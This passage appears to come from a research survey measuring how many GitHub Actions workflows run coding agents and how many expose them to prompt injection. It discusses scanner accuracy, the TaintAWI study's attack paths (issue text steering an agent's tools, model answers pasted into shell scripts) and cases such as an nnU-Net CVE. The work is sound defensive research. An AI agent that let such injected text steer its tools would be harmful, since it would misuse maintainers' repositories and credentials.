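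Similar totals do not necessarily mean that the tools agree. poutine reported 201 privileged triggers and zizmor 196, some of them in the same file. But zizmor flags any trigger such as `pull_request_target`, whereas poutine flags one only if the workflow then does something risky.

Tools still disagree when they use taint analysis. Wang and colleagues extended the method to text that reaches an agent's prompt, and gave ARGUS and CodeQL the same list of prompts as sinks. ARGUS raised 831 alerts and CodeQL raised 1,486 on the same workflows.

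The nine-scanner comparison checked the scanners' accuracy against 54 hand-labelled workflows. Across the seven kinds of weakness that both poutine and zizmor cover, poutine had a precision of 0.57 and a recall of 0.11, so it missed almost nine in ten real weaknesses. More than three quarters of zizmor's findings were false alarms (a precision of 0.23), but its recall was higher, at 0.59.

If precision and recall are known, they can be used to correct a raw count:

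real weaknesses ≈ reported findings × precision ÷ recall

In the full set of 2,722 workflows, zizmor reported 7,979 findings of these seven kinds and poutine reported 607. The corrected figures are about 3,110 and 3,150. The correction nearly removes a thirteenfold difference, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because both corrections depend on the same 71 hand-labelled weaknesses, and poutine's depends on only about eight correct findings. There is even less evidence for injection alone, with 14 labelled cases in five workflows. The researchers also chose the 54 workflows in the labelled sample for variety, so their mix of weaknesses may not match that of the full set.

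### A prevalence figure that depends on one scanner

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) used only zizmor in a much larger study, *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*. They ran it on workflow files before and after 1.9 million changes and found 69,865 security fixes, which they defined as changes that removed at least one finding and added none. They then used zizmor to check whether the same weaknesses remained on the projects' release branches, the older lines of code that maintainers keep for published versions.

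Two of the researchers checked zizmor's findings in 200 random workflow files and reported a precision of 96.8% and a recall of 99.1%. At these rates, 1,000 findings correspond to about 980 real weaknesses, compared with about 390 at the rates from the nine-scanner comparison.

Part of the gap in precision probably comes from unpinned actions, which Ma and colleagues included and the figure of 0.23 leaves out. In the nine-scanner comparison, every unpinned action that zizmor reported was a true positive, but it found only 14% of the unpinned actions, so they can't explain the gap in recall. The two teams also used different versions of the scanner and may have defined weaknesses differently. A reviewer who checks whether a finding matches the scanner's rule will confirm more findings than one who checks whether the setting is dangerous in that workflow.

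A prevalence figure from a single scanner is a count of what that version's rules match. To estimate how many real flaws there are, researchers need to hand-check a sample from the same population, with enough cases of the weakness in question, and search for cases the scanner missed. By this standard, there is good evidence of precision for ARGUS's alerts but weak evidence of recall.

Ma and colleagues also report that zizmor still found weaknesses on 224,392 of 474,490 release branches (47.3%), even though maintainers had fixed them on the default branch. The rate was 66.4% where the fix concerned untrusted text in a script and the release branch had the same workflow file. Most surveys don't look for these flaws, and a survey that reads only default branches would miss them. This matters less for workflows triggered by a new issue or comment, because GitHub always runs the default branch's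 version of those.

Security companies also publish counts, usually with less detail about how they checked them. Legit Security's *GitHub Actions Insecurity* (2024) reports untrusted input inserted through placeholders in more than 7,000 of 2.5 million workflow files, or about 0.3%. The figure comes from a press release that gives no error rate. It is lower than ARGUS's 1.0%, but the two collections and detection methods differ, so the gap is not evidence that workflows have become safer.

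Datadog reports that 38% of organisations have at least one workflow that is open to script injection or has a dangerous trigger. This figure can look more alarming than the others just because it counts organisations. If 1% of workflows had such a flaw, distributed at random, an organisation with 48 workflows would have a 38% chance of having at least one flawed workflow.

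## Counting the workflows that run coding agents

The surveys of ordinary workflows do not show how many run a coding agent. An agentic workflow is stored in the same folder as the files that build and test the project, often under an ordinary name, so it can be identified only by its contents. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched current and past versions of the workflow files in almost 200,000 repositories for signs of an agent.

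On October 3, 2026, the researchers queried SEART, a tool for sampling GitHub projects, for repositories that were not forks and had at least 300 commits (recorded changes). They dropped 143,943 with no commit in the past year, which left 196,938. They could not process 681 of these, mostly because the owners had deleted them or made them private, and they excluded four used to develop GitHub Agentic Workflows, which left 196,253 repositories.

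Agent use played no part in the selection, so the data also include projects without agents and can be used to calculate what share of projects has one. A search for files that mention an agent gives only the number of hits. However, the 300-commit rule excludes small projects, which may use agents differently.

### Four ways to build in an agent

Maintainers can run a coding agent in a workflow by calling a dedicated action, such as Anthropic's Claude Code action, as a step in a job. They can also write a script that runs the agent's command-line program, or describe the task in plain English and let GitHub Agentic Workflows generate the workflow file. A fourth kind of workflow, specific to GitHub's Copilot, has a reserved file name and prepares the agent's environment but does not run the agent.

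The researchers wrote a program that compares each version of each workflow file with a catalogue of signs of coding agents. They built the catalogue from vendors' documentation for nine agents and from 1,122 actions in the Marketplace's AI category, and fixed it before the search began. The final version names 12 agents. Marketplace actions that belong to none of them form a generic group, which may include tools that only make plain language-model calls. The adoption figures exclude this group and the 417 repositories whose only matches were in it.

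Any of the four arrangements counts as strong evidence. A model provider's web address or the name of a secret key is weak evidence, because a project that tests its own chatbot may need both. A file with only weak evidence does not count as agentic.

The search produced 205,832 records. A record is a match in one version of a file, so a workflow that maintainers have edited 50 times can account for 50 records or more.

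### What the hand check found

Two researchers independently read 576 records without seeing how the program had classified them. They agreed on 97.7% and settled the rest by discussion. They confirmed a record only if they found evidence that the workflow ran an agent or, for Copilot's setup file, that it validly configured one. They counted ambiguous cases as wrong.

| Evidence | Records checked | Confirmed | 95% interval |
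|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | 80 | 98.8% | 93.3–99.8% |
| Dedicated action | 128 | 96.1% | 91.2–98.3% |
| Copilot setup file | 30 | 86.7% | 70.3–94.7% |
| Shell command | 116 | 81.9% | 73.9–87.8% |
| Generic AI action | 96 | 51.0% | 41.2–60.8% |
| File the program could not parse | 30 | 46.7% | 30.2–63.9% |
| Weak evidence only | 96 | 42.7% | 33.3–52.7% |

Matches on shell commands were correct less often than matches on dedicated actions because some scripts only install an agent or mention its name. If the accuracy rates for the four kinds of strong evidence apply to the records from October 2026, about 92% of those records are correct. The error rate for repositories could be higher or lower than the rate for records. A repository with several matches is wrongly included only if all of them are false, but many repositories may have just one match.

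The strict rule also excludes some workflows that run working agents. In the last row, more than four in ten of the weak matches involved a working agent, but the adoption figures omit any workflow with only weak matches.

To look for agents that the program had missed, the researchers checked 200 unflagged files from 772 random repositories with workflows. All 200 files contained broad keywords such as "agent", and 11 of them (5.5%) ran an agent. This figure alone isn't enough to calculate recall, the share of all agentic workflows that the program found, because the researchers would also need to know how many unflagged files contain the keywords and how many agents run in files that don't.

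Recall depends on how many unflagged files contain the keywords, as two hypothetical counts show. The program flagged 9,265 workflows that were present in October 2026, of which perhaps 8,500 actually run coding agents. If 10,000 unflagged files contained the keywords, 5.5% of them would be 550 missed agents, and recall would be about 94%. With 100,000 such files, the program would have missed 5,500 agents, and recall would be about 61%. Agents in files without the keywords would lower both figures. The researchers expect to miss agents that a workflow reaches indirectly, for example through a reusable workflow in another repository.

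### How many projects have an agent

At some point, 6,345 repositories had at least one workflow with strong evidence of an agent, and 4,598 still had one at the last snapshot:

6,345 ÷ 196,253 ≈ 3.2%

4,598 ÷ 196,253 ≈ 2.3%

Some of these projects may have only a Copilot setup file, which does not run an agent. The last snapshot contained 992 records of such files, so at least 3,606 repositories (1.8%) had other strong evidence. Removing false matches would lower that figure, and adding missed agents would raise it. The denominator includes projects with no workflows, so the share among projects that use GitHub Actions must be higher.

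Newer projects are more likely to have an agent. Ogenrwot and colleagues found one, past or present, in 7.9% of repositories less than a year old and 2.6% of older ones. The younger repositories make up about an eighth of the sample but roughly 30% of those with an agent. They are also unusually busy, since each reached 300 commits within its first year.

### Why a search for known actions is no longer enough

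Searching for the names of dedicated actions worked fairly well in 2025, but maintainers have since turned to other ways of including agents in workflows. The table shows the methods used in newly detected agentic workflows.

| Method | April to June 2025 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated action | 73.9% | 42.1% |
| Shell command | 7.3% | 27.6% |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | 0.4% | 26.6% |
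| Copilot setup file | 18.4% | 3.7% |

A search for dedicated actions alone would therefore have missed 26% of the new files in the earlier quarter and 58% in the later one. Without the Copilot setup files, the share of workflows with dedicated actions fell even more, from 91% to 44%.

Counting only dedicated actions would also distort comparisons between agents by overstating Claude's share. At the last snapshot, 77% of Claude workflows used dedicated actions, but 51% of Codex workflows used shell commands and 48% of Copilot workflows used GitHub Agentic Workflows.

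### GitHub Agentic Workflows as a format

GitHub (2026) released GitHub Agentic Workflows in public preview in June 2026. To create a workflow, a maintainer writes a Markdown file. Settings at the top specify the trigger, permissions, tools and network access, and the body contains the agent's instructions. A compiler turns this into a second file, an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow.

According to GitHub's documentation, the agent's instructions load when the workflow runs, so an edit to the body of the Markdown file applies from the next run. A change to the settings takes effect only after someone recompiles the file. Researchers should therefore read the compiled file to learn what the agent may do, and the Markdown file to learn what its maintainers asked it to do.

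GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the security design, which assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. The agent runs in a separate container behind a firewall. A proxy outside the container holds the key to the language model and forwards the agent's requests, so the agent never has the key. After the agent finishes, the separate stage that does the writing checks each change the agent proposed. The maintainer decides which kinds of change to allow and how many, for example no more than three pull requests per run.

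With these defaults, an agent has no write access or secrets, so its workflow would not count as exposed even if an outsider could start it. The outsider might still influence what the agent proposes. Maintainers can also change the defaults, so researchers cannot assume that every workflow in this format is safe.

*GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects records of what these workflows did after maintainers installed them. The researchers searched GitHub for the comment that the compiler puts at the top of each generated file and verified 25,014 files in 5,051 repositories. Ogenrwot and colleagues found the format in only 506 repositories, but their sample excluded forks and projects with few commits.

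Only 6,040 of the 25,014 workflows (24%) had a non-empty log for the 90 days to September 21, 2026. Some logs may be missing because they were deleted or access was restricted, but counting files probably overstates the number of active agents. The table covers these 6,040 workflows and their 562,877 logs. A workflow can appear in more than one row.

| Trigger | Workflows | Share of workflows | Share of logs |
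|---|---|---|---|
| `schedule` | 4,766 | 78.9% | 44.9% |
| `workflow_dispatch` (started by hand) | 971 | 16.1% | 8.2% |
| `pull_request` | 365 | 6.0% | 10.9% |
| `issues` | 304 | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| `issue_comment` | 171 | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| `pull_request_target` | 59 | 1.0% | 13.1% |

Most of these workflows run on a schedule, which outsiders cannot trigger. At most 534 of them (8.8%) ran in response to an issue, an issue comment or `pull_request_target`, but these three triggers account for 28% of the logs. The researchers saved the account behind each run but did not report how many belonged to outsiders.

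A trigger can also fire without the agent running. Nearly two thirds of the log archives that Khelifi and colleagues downloaded were empty. They examined 2,900 of these early on, and 2,699 showed only skipped jobs. One reason, according to GitHub's documentation, is that a workflow that waits for a typed command starts on every comment, then stops if the comment doesn't begin with that command.

Running an agent on a schedule limits who can start it, but not what it reads. One weekly workflow in the GH-AWTrace data collects feedback on merged pull requests and proposes changes to the project's instructions for Copilot. In August 2026 it examined 49 pull requests, and a maintainer revised its proposal before accepting it.

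### Safeguards in the workflow files

Ogenrwot and colleagues recorded which safeguards the 9,265 agentic workflows declared at the last snapshot. They inferred that 38.4% of the workflows review code, 34.4% triage issues or similar contributions, and 5.7% implement changes. Review and triage both tend to involve text that other people have written.

Among workflows that start on an issue or comment, 85% restrict who can start them, but only 19% declare token permissions. At least 66% therefore restrict who can start them without declaring token permissions. Scheduled and manually started workflows are less likely to restrict people and more likely to declare permissions.

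The 19% is lower than the 25% that Huang and Lin found in ordinary workflows in 2024. But Ogenrwot and colleagues do not state whether they counted permissions that a file sets for a single job. If they didn't, the comparable figure from Huang and Lin is 15.5%, which is slightly lower than the 19% for agentic workflows.

The search found 327 agentic workflows with the `pull_request_target` trigger. Only 55% of them restrict who can start the run, and the researchers detected no restriction in the other 147 or so. They took their snapshot two months before GitHub was scheduled to start blocking this trigger by default.

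These 147 workflows are not confirmed flaws. Some of the agents may have read-only tokens and no valuable secrets, and others may never read the outsider's text.

A workflow may also limit who can trigger the agent through a default setting that does not appear in the workflow file. According to *Security* (2025), in the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Code action, the action runs only for users with write access unless a maintainer lifts the requirement. The page describes lifting it as a significant security risk. OpenAI's *Security* describes the same default for the Codex action. GitHub Agentic Workflows also run only for people with write access or a higher role by default, according to Copilot Academy's *Agentic Workflows Developer Guide*.

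Ogenrwot and colleagues do not explain how they treated checks built into an action. They call their data on restrictions exploratory and warn against using them as a definitive security assessment. If they looked only for conditions written in the workflow file, they would have counted a Claude workflow that relied on the built-in check as unrestricted, and the true share with a guard would be higher than 85%. Assuming that every workflow using an action with a built-in check is guarded would overstate the share, because some maintainers switch the check off, as in the issue labeller that admits everybody.

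GitHub Agentic Workflows also protect agents in public repositories with a filter that normally hides issues and comments unless their author is an owner, member or collaborator. GitHub lists this as the default even where the settings do not mention it. GH-AWTrace includes a log in which the filter stopped an agent from reading an issue it was supposed to triage, and the agent reported that it could not finish the job. A survey of that project's files might have counted the agent as reading untrusted input.

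The filter prevents triage of outsiders' issues, so GitHub tells maintainers to turn it off for that purpose. The setting that turns it off is visible in the file, so its absence can be better evidence of protection in this format than the absence of a token permissions setting is in an ordinary workflow.

### Safeguards in the agent's instructions

Maintainers can also put safeguards in the instructions. In *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026) studied the Markdown files behind GitHub Agentic Workflows. They started with 4,533 generated files that an earlier search had found in 1,528 repositories. They kept the 365 repositories with at least ten stars and traced the generated files to their Markdown sources. After removing files that were empty or not in English, they had 1,248 sources in 276 repositories.

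Two of the researchers read a random sample of 294 files and labelled the kinds of instruction in each. They could label 288. Almost all described a task (97.6%) and an expected output (95.8%), but only 25.0% contained any safety instruction:

| Safety instruction | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Limits on the agent's environment, such as read-only commands | 13.9% |
| Defence against prompt injection | 9.4% |
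| Protection of secrets or personal data | 7.3% |
| How to handle security weaknesses | 6.3% |

The 9.4% corresponds to 27 files. With a sample of this size, the true share could be from about 6.5% to 13%. Labelling also involved judgement, and the two readers agreed on 83.6% of decisions across all labels before they discussed their differences.

This figure covers only warnings in the workflows' instructions. The researchers did not read the settings above the instructions, so the figure excludes the firewall, the filter and the limits on writing, and is not the share of workflows that have protection. It also includes agents that may never see an outsider's text and have less need of a warning. A better measure would be the share with a warning among workflows that read untrusted input, but the study does not separate those workflows from the rest.

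In one Microsoft project, the instructions tell the agent to post at most one comment, and a setting enforces the same limit. The setting holds even if the agent ignores the instruction, so a survey should give more weight to an enforced limit than to an instruction that warns about prompt injection.

### How long the results stay valid

Maintainers often change these files. Khelifi and colleagues followed 348 of the Markdown files in 43 repositories for four months and found that 78.2% still received updates in the fourth month. The rate for all files is probably lower, because the study included only files with at least 120 days between the first and last change, which excludes files that maintainers wrote once and never changed.

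In the typical project, 74.5% of changes touched the settings, 50.0% touched the instructions, and some touched both. Changes to settings alone rose from 36.7% of all changes in the first month to 71.7% in the fourth. The settings include permissions and triggers, but also schedules and other details that have little to do with security. The researchers did not track safeguards separately, so their results don't show whether protection improved.

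Of the 365 repositories, 108 (29.6%) had at least one workflow whose Markdown source was in another repository. If the owner of that source adds or removes a safeguard, projects that copied it may adopt the change when they next update and compile their copies. Researchers who count each copy separately may therefore count one person's decision many times.

Projects also often remove their agents. Ogenrwot and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate how long projects keep them, which allows for recent adopters having had less time to remove them. By this estimate, 10% of repositories lost all their detected agentic workflows within a month, 20% within three months and 44% within a year. Another 174 repositories removed theirs on the day they added them. The share of all adopters with none left at the last snapshot was lower, at 27.5%, because many had adopted an agent recently.

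Some of these removals were made together, so they are not independent decisions. The software company Pulumi removed Copilot setup files from 33 repositories at once, and the removals from 32 repositories for packages in the R programming language all happened on September 13, 2026. Some agents may also have been moved rather than removed. If an organisation moves its agent into a reusable workflow in another repository, the search no longer finds it in the original project, although the agent may still be reading that project's issues.

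## Tracing untrusted text into agent prompts

In a study published in May 2026, Wang and colleagues tried to measure how many agents in agentic workflows read text written by strangers. A count of the workflows shows only how many projects run an agent. Muralee and colleagues had used taint analysis to trace untrusted text into shell commands, and Wang and colleagues extended it to language model prompts. The study covers 13,392 workflows in 10,792 repositories.

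They judged 496 of the workflows studied (3.7%) exploitable. In most of these, the outsider's text reaches only a plain call to a language model. In 103 of them (0.8% of all workflows studied), an outsider could steer an agent that has tools.

### Two patterns of injection

In prompt-to-agent injection, an outsider's text enters an agent's prompt, and the agent may then misuse its tools. In prompt-to-script injection, the text influences a model's output, and a later step acts on that output as if it were trustworthy.

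The issue labeller has both flaws. An outsider's issue might cause the agent to use its shell for something other than labelling. It might also cause the agent to return an unwanted label, which the script in the second job would then attach.

The second pattern doesn't need an agent. A model that summarises new issues can only return text, but if a script pastes that text into a shell command, part of it may run as a command, just as an issue title could. The damage therefore depends on how the script uses the text, and an attacker can gain little if the script accepts only labels from a fixed list.

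Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who can open issues, comment and propose changes, but cannot edit workflow files, settings, protected branches or secrets. They left out attacks that require breaking out of a sandbox or taking over a maintainer's account, as well as script injection with no model involved. If a sandbox or tool policy limited an agent, they counted only what it could do within those limits.

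### What each action allows

Tracing text into a prompt requires identifying which of an action's inputs are included in it. The researchers collected 1,027 actions from the Marketplace's AI category and found eight more by keyword search. Of these 1,035 actions, 1,033 had a metadata file they could analyse.

A language model then read each action's metadata, documentation and code. It recorded whether the action runs an agent, which inputs become part of a prompt, which outputs contain the agent's answer, and whether the action can check who is calling it. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 of these records and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. They also reviewed the most widely used actions by hand.

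| Property | Actions | Share of 1,033 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs an agent with tools | 160 | 15.5% |
| Calls a language model without clear tool use | 572 | 55.4% |
| Uses no language model | 301 | 29.1% |
| Lets the workflow write part of the prompt | 453 | 43.9% |
| Passes the model's answer to later steps | 371 | 35.9% |
| Can check who is calling | 21 | 2.0% |

The last row makes protection look rarer than it is, because almost a third of the actions have no model to protect and developers use a few actions far more than the rest. Only 2% of the actions offer a check, but these include Anthropic's Claude Code action and OpenAI's Codex action, which together appear in about 5,700 of the workflows. A check was therefore available in roughly two fifths of the workflows.

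The 301 actions without a model also affect the rates, because workflows that call them seem to have stayed among the 13,392 even though they can't produce a finding. It is hard to tell how many such workflows there are. In one place, Wang and colleagues list 10 actions with at least 100 uses, but in another they mention 22. If the other 12 are actions without a model, they would account for at least 1,200 uses, and leaving those workflows out would raise the 3.7% to about 4.1%.

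### How the tool follows the text

The researchers searched GitHub, excluding forks, for workflow files that name one of the actions. This method misses workflows that run an agent without a dedicated action. Most of the new agentic workflows that Ogenrwot and colleagues detected in the third quarter of 2026 ran agents this way.

The search may also have missed files that use the actions it does cover, because GitHub's code search cuts off long lists of results. Wang and colleagues split large queries into smaller ones to reduce this problem, but the 496 is still not a total for GitHub.

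The analysis tool, TaintAWI, converts each file into a description of its triggers, jobs, steps and permissions. It then builds a graph of where data can move. For the labeller, the graph runs from the issue's title and body to the prompt, from the agent's answer to the first job's output, and from there to the script in the second job. With the connections between steps and jobs switched off, TaintAWI found only 89 of the 496 cases.

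Taint analysis usually tracks untrusted input as a program copies or transforms it. It can't track input through a language model in the same way, because the model's answer may depend on an outsider's text without containing any of its words. Wang and colleagues therefore treated everything a model returns as untrusted if untrusted text reaches its prompt. This rule is cautious, since many answers will be harmless whatever the issue contains. The results depend heavily on it, and only the 103 agent cases remain without it.

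TaintAWI next looks for guards. Some are settings of the action, such as a list of permitted users. Others are conditions in the workflow, such as requiring that the author be a collaborator or that a maintainer first add a label. TaintAWI checks a setting's value as well as its name, so a list that admits everybody doesn't count as a guard. A sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions doesn't count either.

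Analyzing all 13,392 files took just over 12 minutes on one server. Other researchers could repeat the analysis with little computing time, but they would have to update the list of actions and review the results by hand.

### From 881 workflows to 496

| Stage | Workflows | Share of 13,392 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text has a path to an agent, or through a model's answer to a script | 881 | 6.6% |
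| A guard blocks the path | 362 | 2.7% |
| TaintAWI reports a flaw | 519 | 3.9% |
| The researchers confirm it | 496 | 3.7% |
| The confirmed flaw lets an outsider steer an agent | 103 | 0.8% |

The 496 cases occur in 440 repositories, about 4.1% of those studied. The untrusted text is an issue title or body in 86.5% of cases, a pull request title or description in 10.1%, a comment or review in 4.8%, and branch or commit information in 3.6%. Some cases fall into more than one category.

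These percentages apply only to projects that already use an action from the researchers' list. They can't be compared directly with the 1.0% of workflows for which ARGUS raised an alert, because the ARGUS collection included every kind of workflow.

Of the 362 guarded workflows, 306 relied on the action's own check, 27 on a condition in the workflow and 29 on both. So only 56 of the 881 (6.4%) had an effective check that the maintainers had written. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers of actions should provide guards by default, because workflow authors rarely add them.

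Overall, 41.1% of the workflows with a path had an effective guard, but the share was at most about 6% among those that use GitHub's `ai-inference` and between 73% and 78% among the rest. `ai-inference`, an action for plain language-model calls, cannot check who is calling, so the 335 workflows protected by an action's own check must use other actions. Of the 496 confirmed cases, 393 involve `ai-inference`.

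The figure for the first group is close to that of Ogenrwot and colleagues, who detected a restriction in 85% of agentic workflows triggered by issues or comments, although the two studies define their groups differently. Most maintainers who put outsiders' text into an agent's prompt have something in place to stop outsiders from starting the agent.

### Rates for individual actions

Dividing the confirmed cases by the number of workflows found for each action gives very uneven rates.

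| Action | Workflows found | Confirmed cases | Rate | Check on the caller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ai-inference` | 795 | 393 | 49% | None |
| `run-gemini-cli` | 244 | 31 | 13% | None |
| `claude-code-base-action` | 227 | 20 | 9% | None |
| `codex-action` | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
| `claude-code-action` | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |

The two counts may not match exactly, because the first comes from the search for files and the researchers lost about 5% of the files before the analysis. But a mismatch of that size cannot explain a rate about 200 times as high for the first action as for the last.

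According to the published totals, 26 of the 419 prompt-to-script cases are also prompt-to-agent cases. The other 393 are prompt-to-script only, which matches the number of `ai-inference` cases. The cases that use other actions are the 103 prompt-to-agent cases.

The 13,392 workflows include many without an agent, so 0.8% is too low a rate for agentic workflows. The seven agent actions with at least 100 uses have 6,795 uses in total. If these were the only agentic workflows in the collection, the rate would be 1.5%, so the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.5%.

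The Claude Code action's low rate is probably due to its default check for write access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, maintainers who want to allow people without write access have to name them in a setting and supply a separate token. Anthropic's base action runs the same agent but has no such check, and its rate is about 35 times as high. Maintainers who choose the base action may differ in other ways, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

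A guard can also be present but ineffective. *CVE-2026-44246 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in nnU-Net, a tool for analysing medical images. Its triage workflow used the Claude Code action and filled the list of permitted outsiders with the name of whoever had opened the issue, so anyone could get on the list by opening one. A survey that checked only whether the setting was present might have counted this workflow as restricted. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2.4.1.

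### One template, 93 findings

The rate for `ai-inference` is high partly because sorting, summarising and screening new issues are obvious uses for its cheap model calls, and all involve text from strangers. GitHub encouraged such uses. An example on its blog runs the action on every new issue and pull request to detect spam, with permission to write to both.

Workflows can also inherit unsafe code from templates. One of GitHub's official templates, `summary.yml`, asked a model to summarise each new issue and posted the summary as a comment. The template pasted the model's answer directly into a shell command. In late February 2026 GitHub changed it to pass the answer through an environment variable, the usual fix for script injection, but existing copies don't update automatically. Wang and colleagues found the older version in 93 of the 519 workflows that TaintAWI reported.

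About 18% of the reported flaws therefore trace back to one file. The researchers do not state how many of the 93 they confirmed, but it must be at least 70 because they rejected only 23 reports in total. Each case is a real instance of the flaw, and each project has to repair its own copy. But the maintainers did not make 93 independent decisions, and a count of distinct designs would be much smaller than 496.

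Google's Gemini action had a similar problem. One of its official example workflows collected open issues on a schedule, had the model choose labels, and passed the answer to a script that applied them. The script checked the labels but not whether the issue number was one the model had been given, so text in one issue could change the labels on another. Google has since corrected the example. Wang and colleagues report that more than 100 workflows had adopted it or a close variant, but they confirmed only 31 cases for this action. Some variants may have had guards, and TaintAWI may have missed others because the example gets the issues by running a command rather than from the event that starts the workflow.

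The count for `ai-inference` also became outdated quickly. On July 30, 2026, GitHub shut down GitHub Models, the service that supplied the action's models (GitHub, 2026). Willison (2026), in *GitHub Models is now retired*, describes learning of the shutdown when one of his workflow runs failed. Many of the 393 workflows probably stopped working too, unless their maintainers moved them to another service. Their files may still exist, so a new survey of files could count them again. The shutdown should affect the 103 agent cases much less, because they use other actions.

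### Other scanners and missed cases

Wang and colleagues ran four other tools on the same workflows. Two of them, an open-source program called Prompt Injection Scanner and a set of search rules from the security company Aikido, were designed to find prompt injection. The other two were ARGUS and CodeQL, which the researchers had adapted to recognise prompts.

| Tool | Alerts | Found among the 496 | Found among the 103 agent cases |
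|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 | 76% |
| Aikido's rules | 1,658 | 73 | 71% |
| ARGUS | 831 | 66 | 64% |
| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 | 74% |
| TaintAWI | 519 | 496 | 100% |

TaintAWI found 418 more of the confirmed cases than the best of the other tools, but 393 of these are `ai-inference` cases. The researchers did not give ARGUS and CodeQL the rule about model answers, because that would have meant rebuilding the central part of TaintAWI inside them. For agents alone, TaintAWI found 103 cases and the best of the other tools found 78. This comparison still favours TaintAWI, because the researchers drew the confirmed cases from its own reports, so it could not miss any of them.

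To find flaws that TaintAWI had missed, the researchers checked 400 alerts that it had not raised, 100 from each of the four other tools. Of these, 13 (about 3%) were real flaws. TaintAWI missed them mostly because its list of prompts and outputs was incomplete or because it could not follow some scripts.

The four tools raised about 5,800 such alerts in total, some of them on the same workflows, and Prompt Injection Scanner alone raised about 2,000. If 3.25% of them are real, TaintAWI missed somewhere between 65 and 190 cases:

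0.0325 × 2,000 ≈ 65

0.0325 × 5,800 ≈ 190

The true rate would then be between 4.2% and 5.1% of the workflows, not 3.7%, and TaintAWI's recall between about 72% and 88%. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers did not publish each tool's results separately. It also leaves out any flaw that all five tools missed.

### What "exploitable" means here

Wang and colleagues confirmed 95.6% of their tool's 519 reports, and they give this figure as its precision. They confirmed a report by reading the workflow and judging that their assumed attacker could exploit it. They did not attack the live projects, which would have been improper without permission, so the figure measures how often they agreed with their tool, not how often an attack would succeed.

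They acknowledge that a path in a file may be hard to use in practice because of a repository's policies, missing secrets, failed runs or undocumented behaviour in an action. Khelifi and colleagues likewise note that workflow files describe intended behaviour, not what happened in a run.

Several details suggest that some of the 496 would fail:

- **Inactive projects:** 343 of the cases were previously unknown. The researchers gave priority to the 187 whose repositories had at least one star or one successful workflow run. By that rule the other 156 had neither, so nothing shows that those workflows ever worked.
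- **Pull requests from forks:** the text came from a pull request's title or description in 50 cases. TaintAWI considers public pull requests reachable by outsiders, but under the ordinary `pull_request` trigger a fork's run has little access to misuse. The study does not break these cases down by trigger.
- **Agents without useful tools:** TaintAWI's rule for agents requires only that untrusted text reach the prompt of an action that can run an agent. Anthropic states that when a workflow gives the Claude Code action a plain-text prompt, Claude has no shell or access to GitHub's interface until the maintainer grants it. The researchers may have taken this into account when they reviewed the cases.

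*We cannot simulate AI security research*, by the developers of GitInject, a system for testing attacks on real but temporary repositories, goes further and argues that most of these flaws probably could not be exploited in practice. An attacker has to start the workflow, get text in front of the model, deceive the model and do real damage with a limited token. The developers add that outsiders cannot start most of the workflows they examined unless a maintainer changes a setting, which almost nobody does.

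That last observation fits the Claude Code action, where only 13 of 5,212 workflows were confirmed. It applies less well to the 496 workflows, because TaintAWI had already removed those with an effective guard, and `ai-inference` has no such setting to change. The objections about deceiving the model and doing damage are stronger, because reading a workflow file cannot settle either question. But the essay does not test the 496 workflows, so its "most" is also a judgement. The essay also acknowledges that reading files can miss flaws, and describes an attack that was discovered only by running a workflow, because the attack depended on where another action had stored the token.

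The damage a successful attack could do also varies. Wang and colleagues found that 78.8% of the confirmed cases could affect something on GitHub, such as a label or comment, 61.9% involved a shell or other tool, and 16.3% could write files. Only four cases (0.8%) involved sending data over the network. In the nnU-Net case, MITRE's *CVE-2026-44246* (2026) describes an agent that could run commands and had permission to comment on the current issue and change its labels. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the technical impact "partial" and noted that a proof of concept existed. An attacker could have misused the project's account to post comments or change labels, which is a real flaw but much less serious than publishing a malicious release.

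Maintainers' replies provide some outside confirmation. The researchers formally reported 85 of the 187 prioritised cases. The other 102 were in repositories with no private way to report a flaw, so the researchers first asked the maintainers to provide one. By publication, they had received 26 replies, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the cases. The published list marks the other two as acknowledged. One of them is the Gemini example, which Google later corrected.

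The acceptance rate among those who replied is 92%, but replies cover only 14% of the prioritised cases. Only seven of the 26 replies concern agents, and the published list marks five of those cases as fixed. The other 19 concern `ai-inference`. The projects are also not typical of widely used software. Ten of the 23 repositories on the list had fewer than ten stars, and one project had more than half of the list's combined total of about 130,000 stars.

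### Agents that fetch the text themselves

TaintAWI looks for text that a workflow pastes into a prompt, but many agents get their text another way. For example, a workflow may tell the agent only that there is a new issue, which the agent then reads with its own tools.

The Claude Code action does much of its work without any text pasted into its prompt. In what Anthropic calls automation mode, the workflow supplies a prompt, and a maintainer could paste an issue into it. In interactive mode, the workflow supplies no prompt, and the action responds when someone mentions `@claude` in a comment, review or new issue. Searching the prompt field of an interactive workflow for untrusted text will find nothing, because the field is empty.

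Even in automation mode, the untrusted text may not appear in the workflow file. One of Anthropic's examples runs every morning with a fixed prompt to summarize the previous day's commits and the open issues. The workflow gives the agent one tool to list commits and another to list issues. Strangers may have written any of those issues, but none of their text passes through the file. The check for write access doesn't apply either, because no user starts a scheduled run.

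TaintAWI found a path in 881 workflows, at least 469 of which used neither the Claude Code action nor the Codex action. So at most 412 of the roughly 5,700 workflows with those two actions, or about 7%, had a path that it detected, with or without a guard. In the other 93%, the agent may read no outside text, or it may read a great deal that TaintAWI could not detect. The study's results do not separate these two groups.

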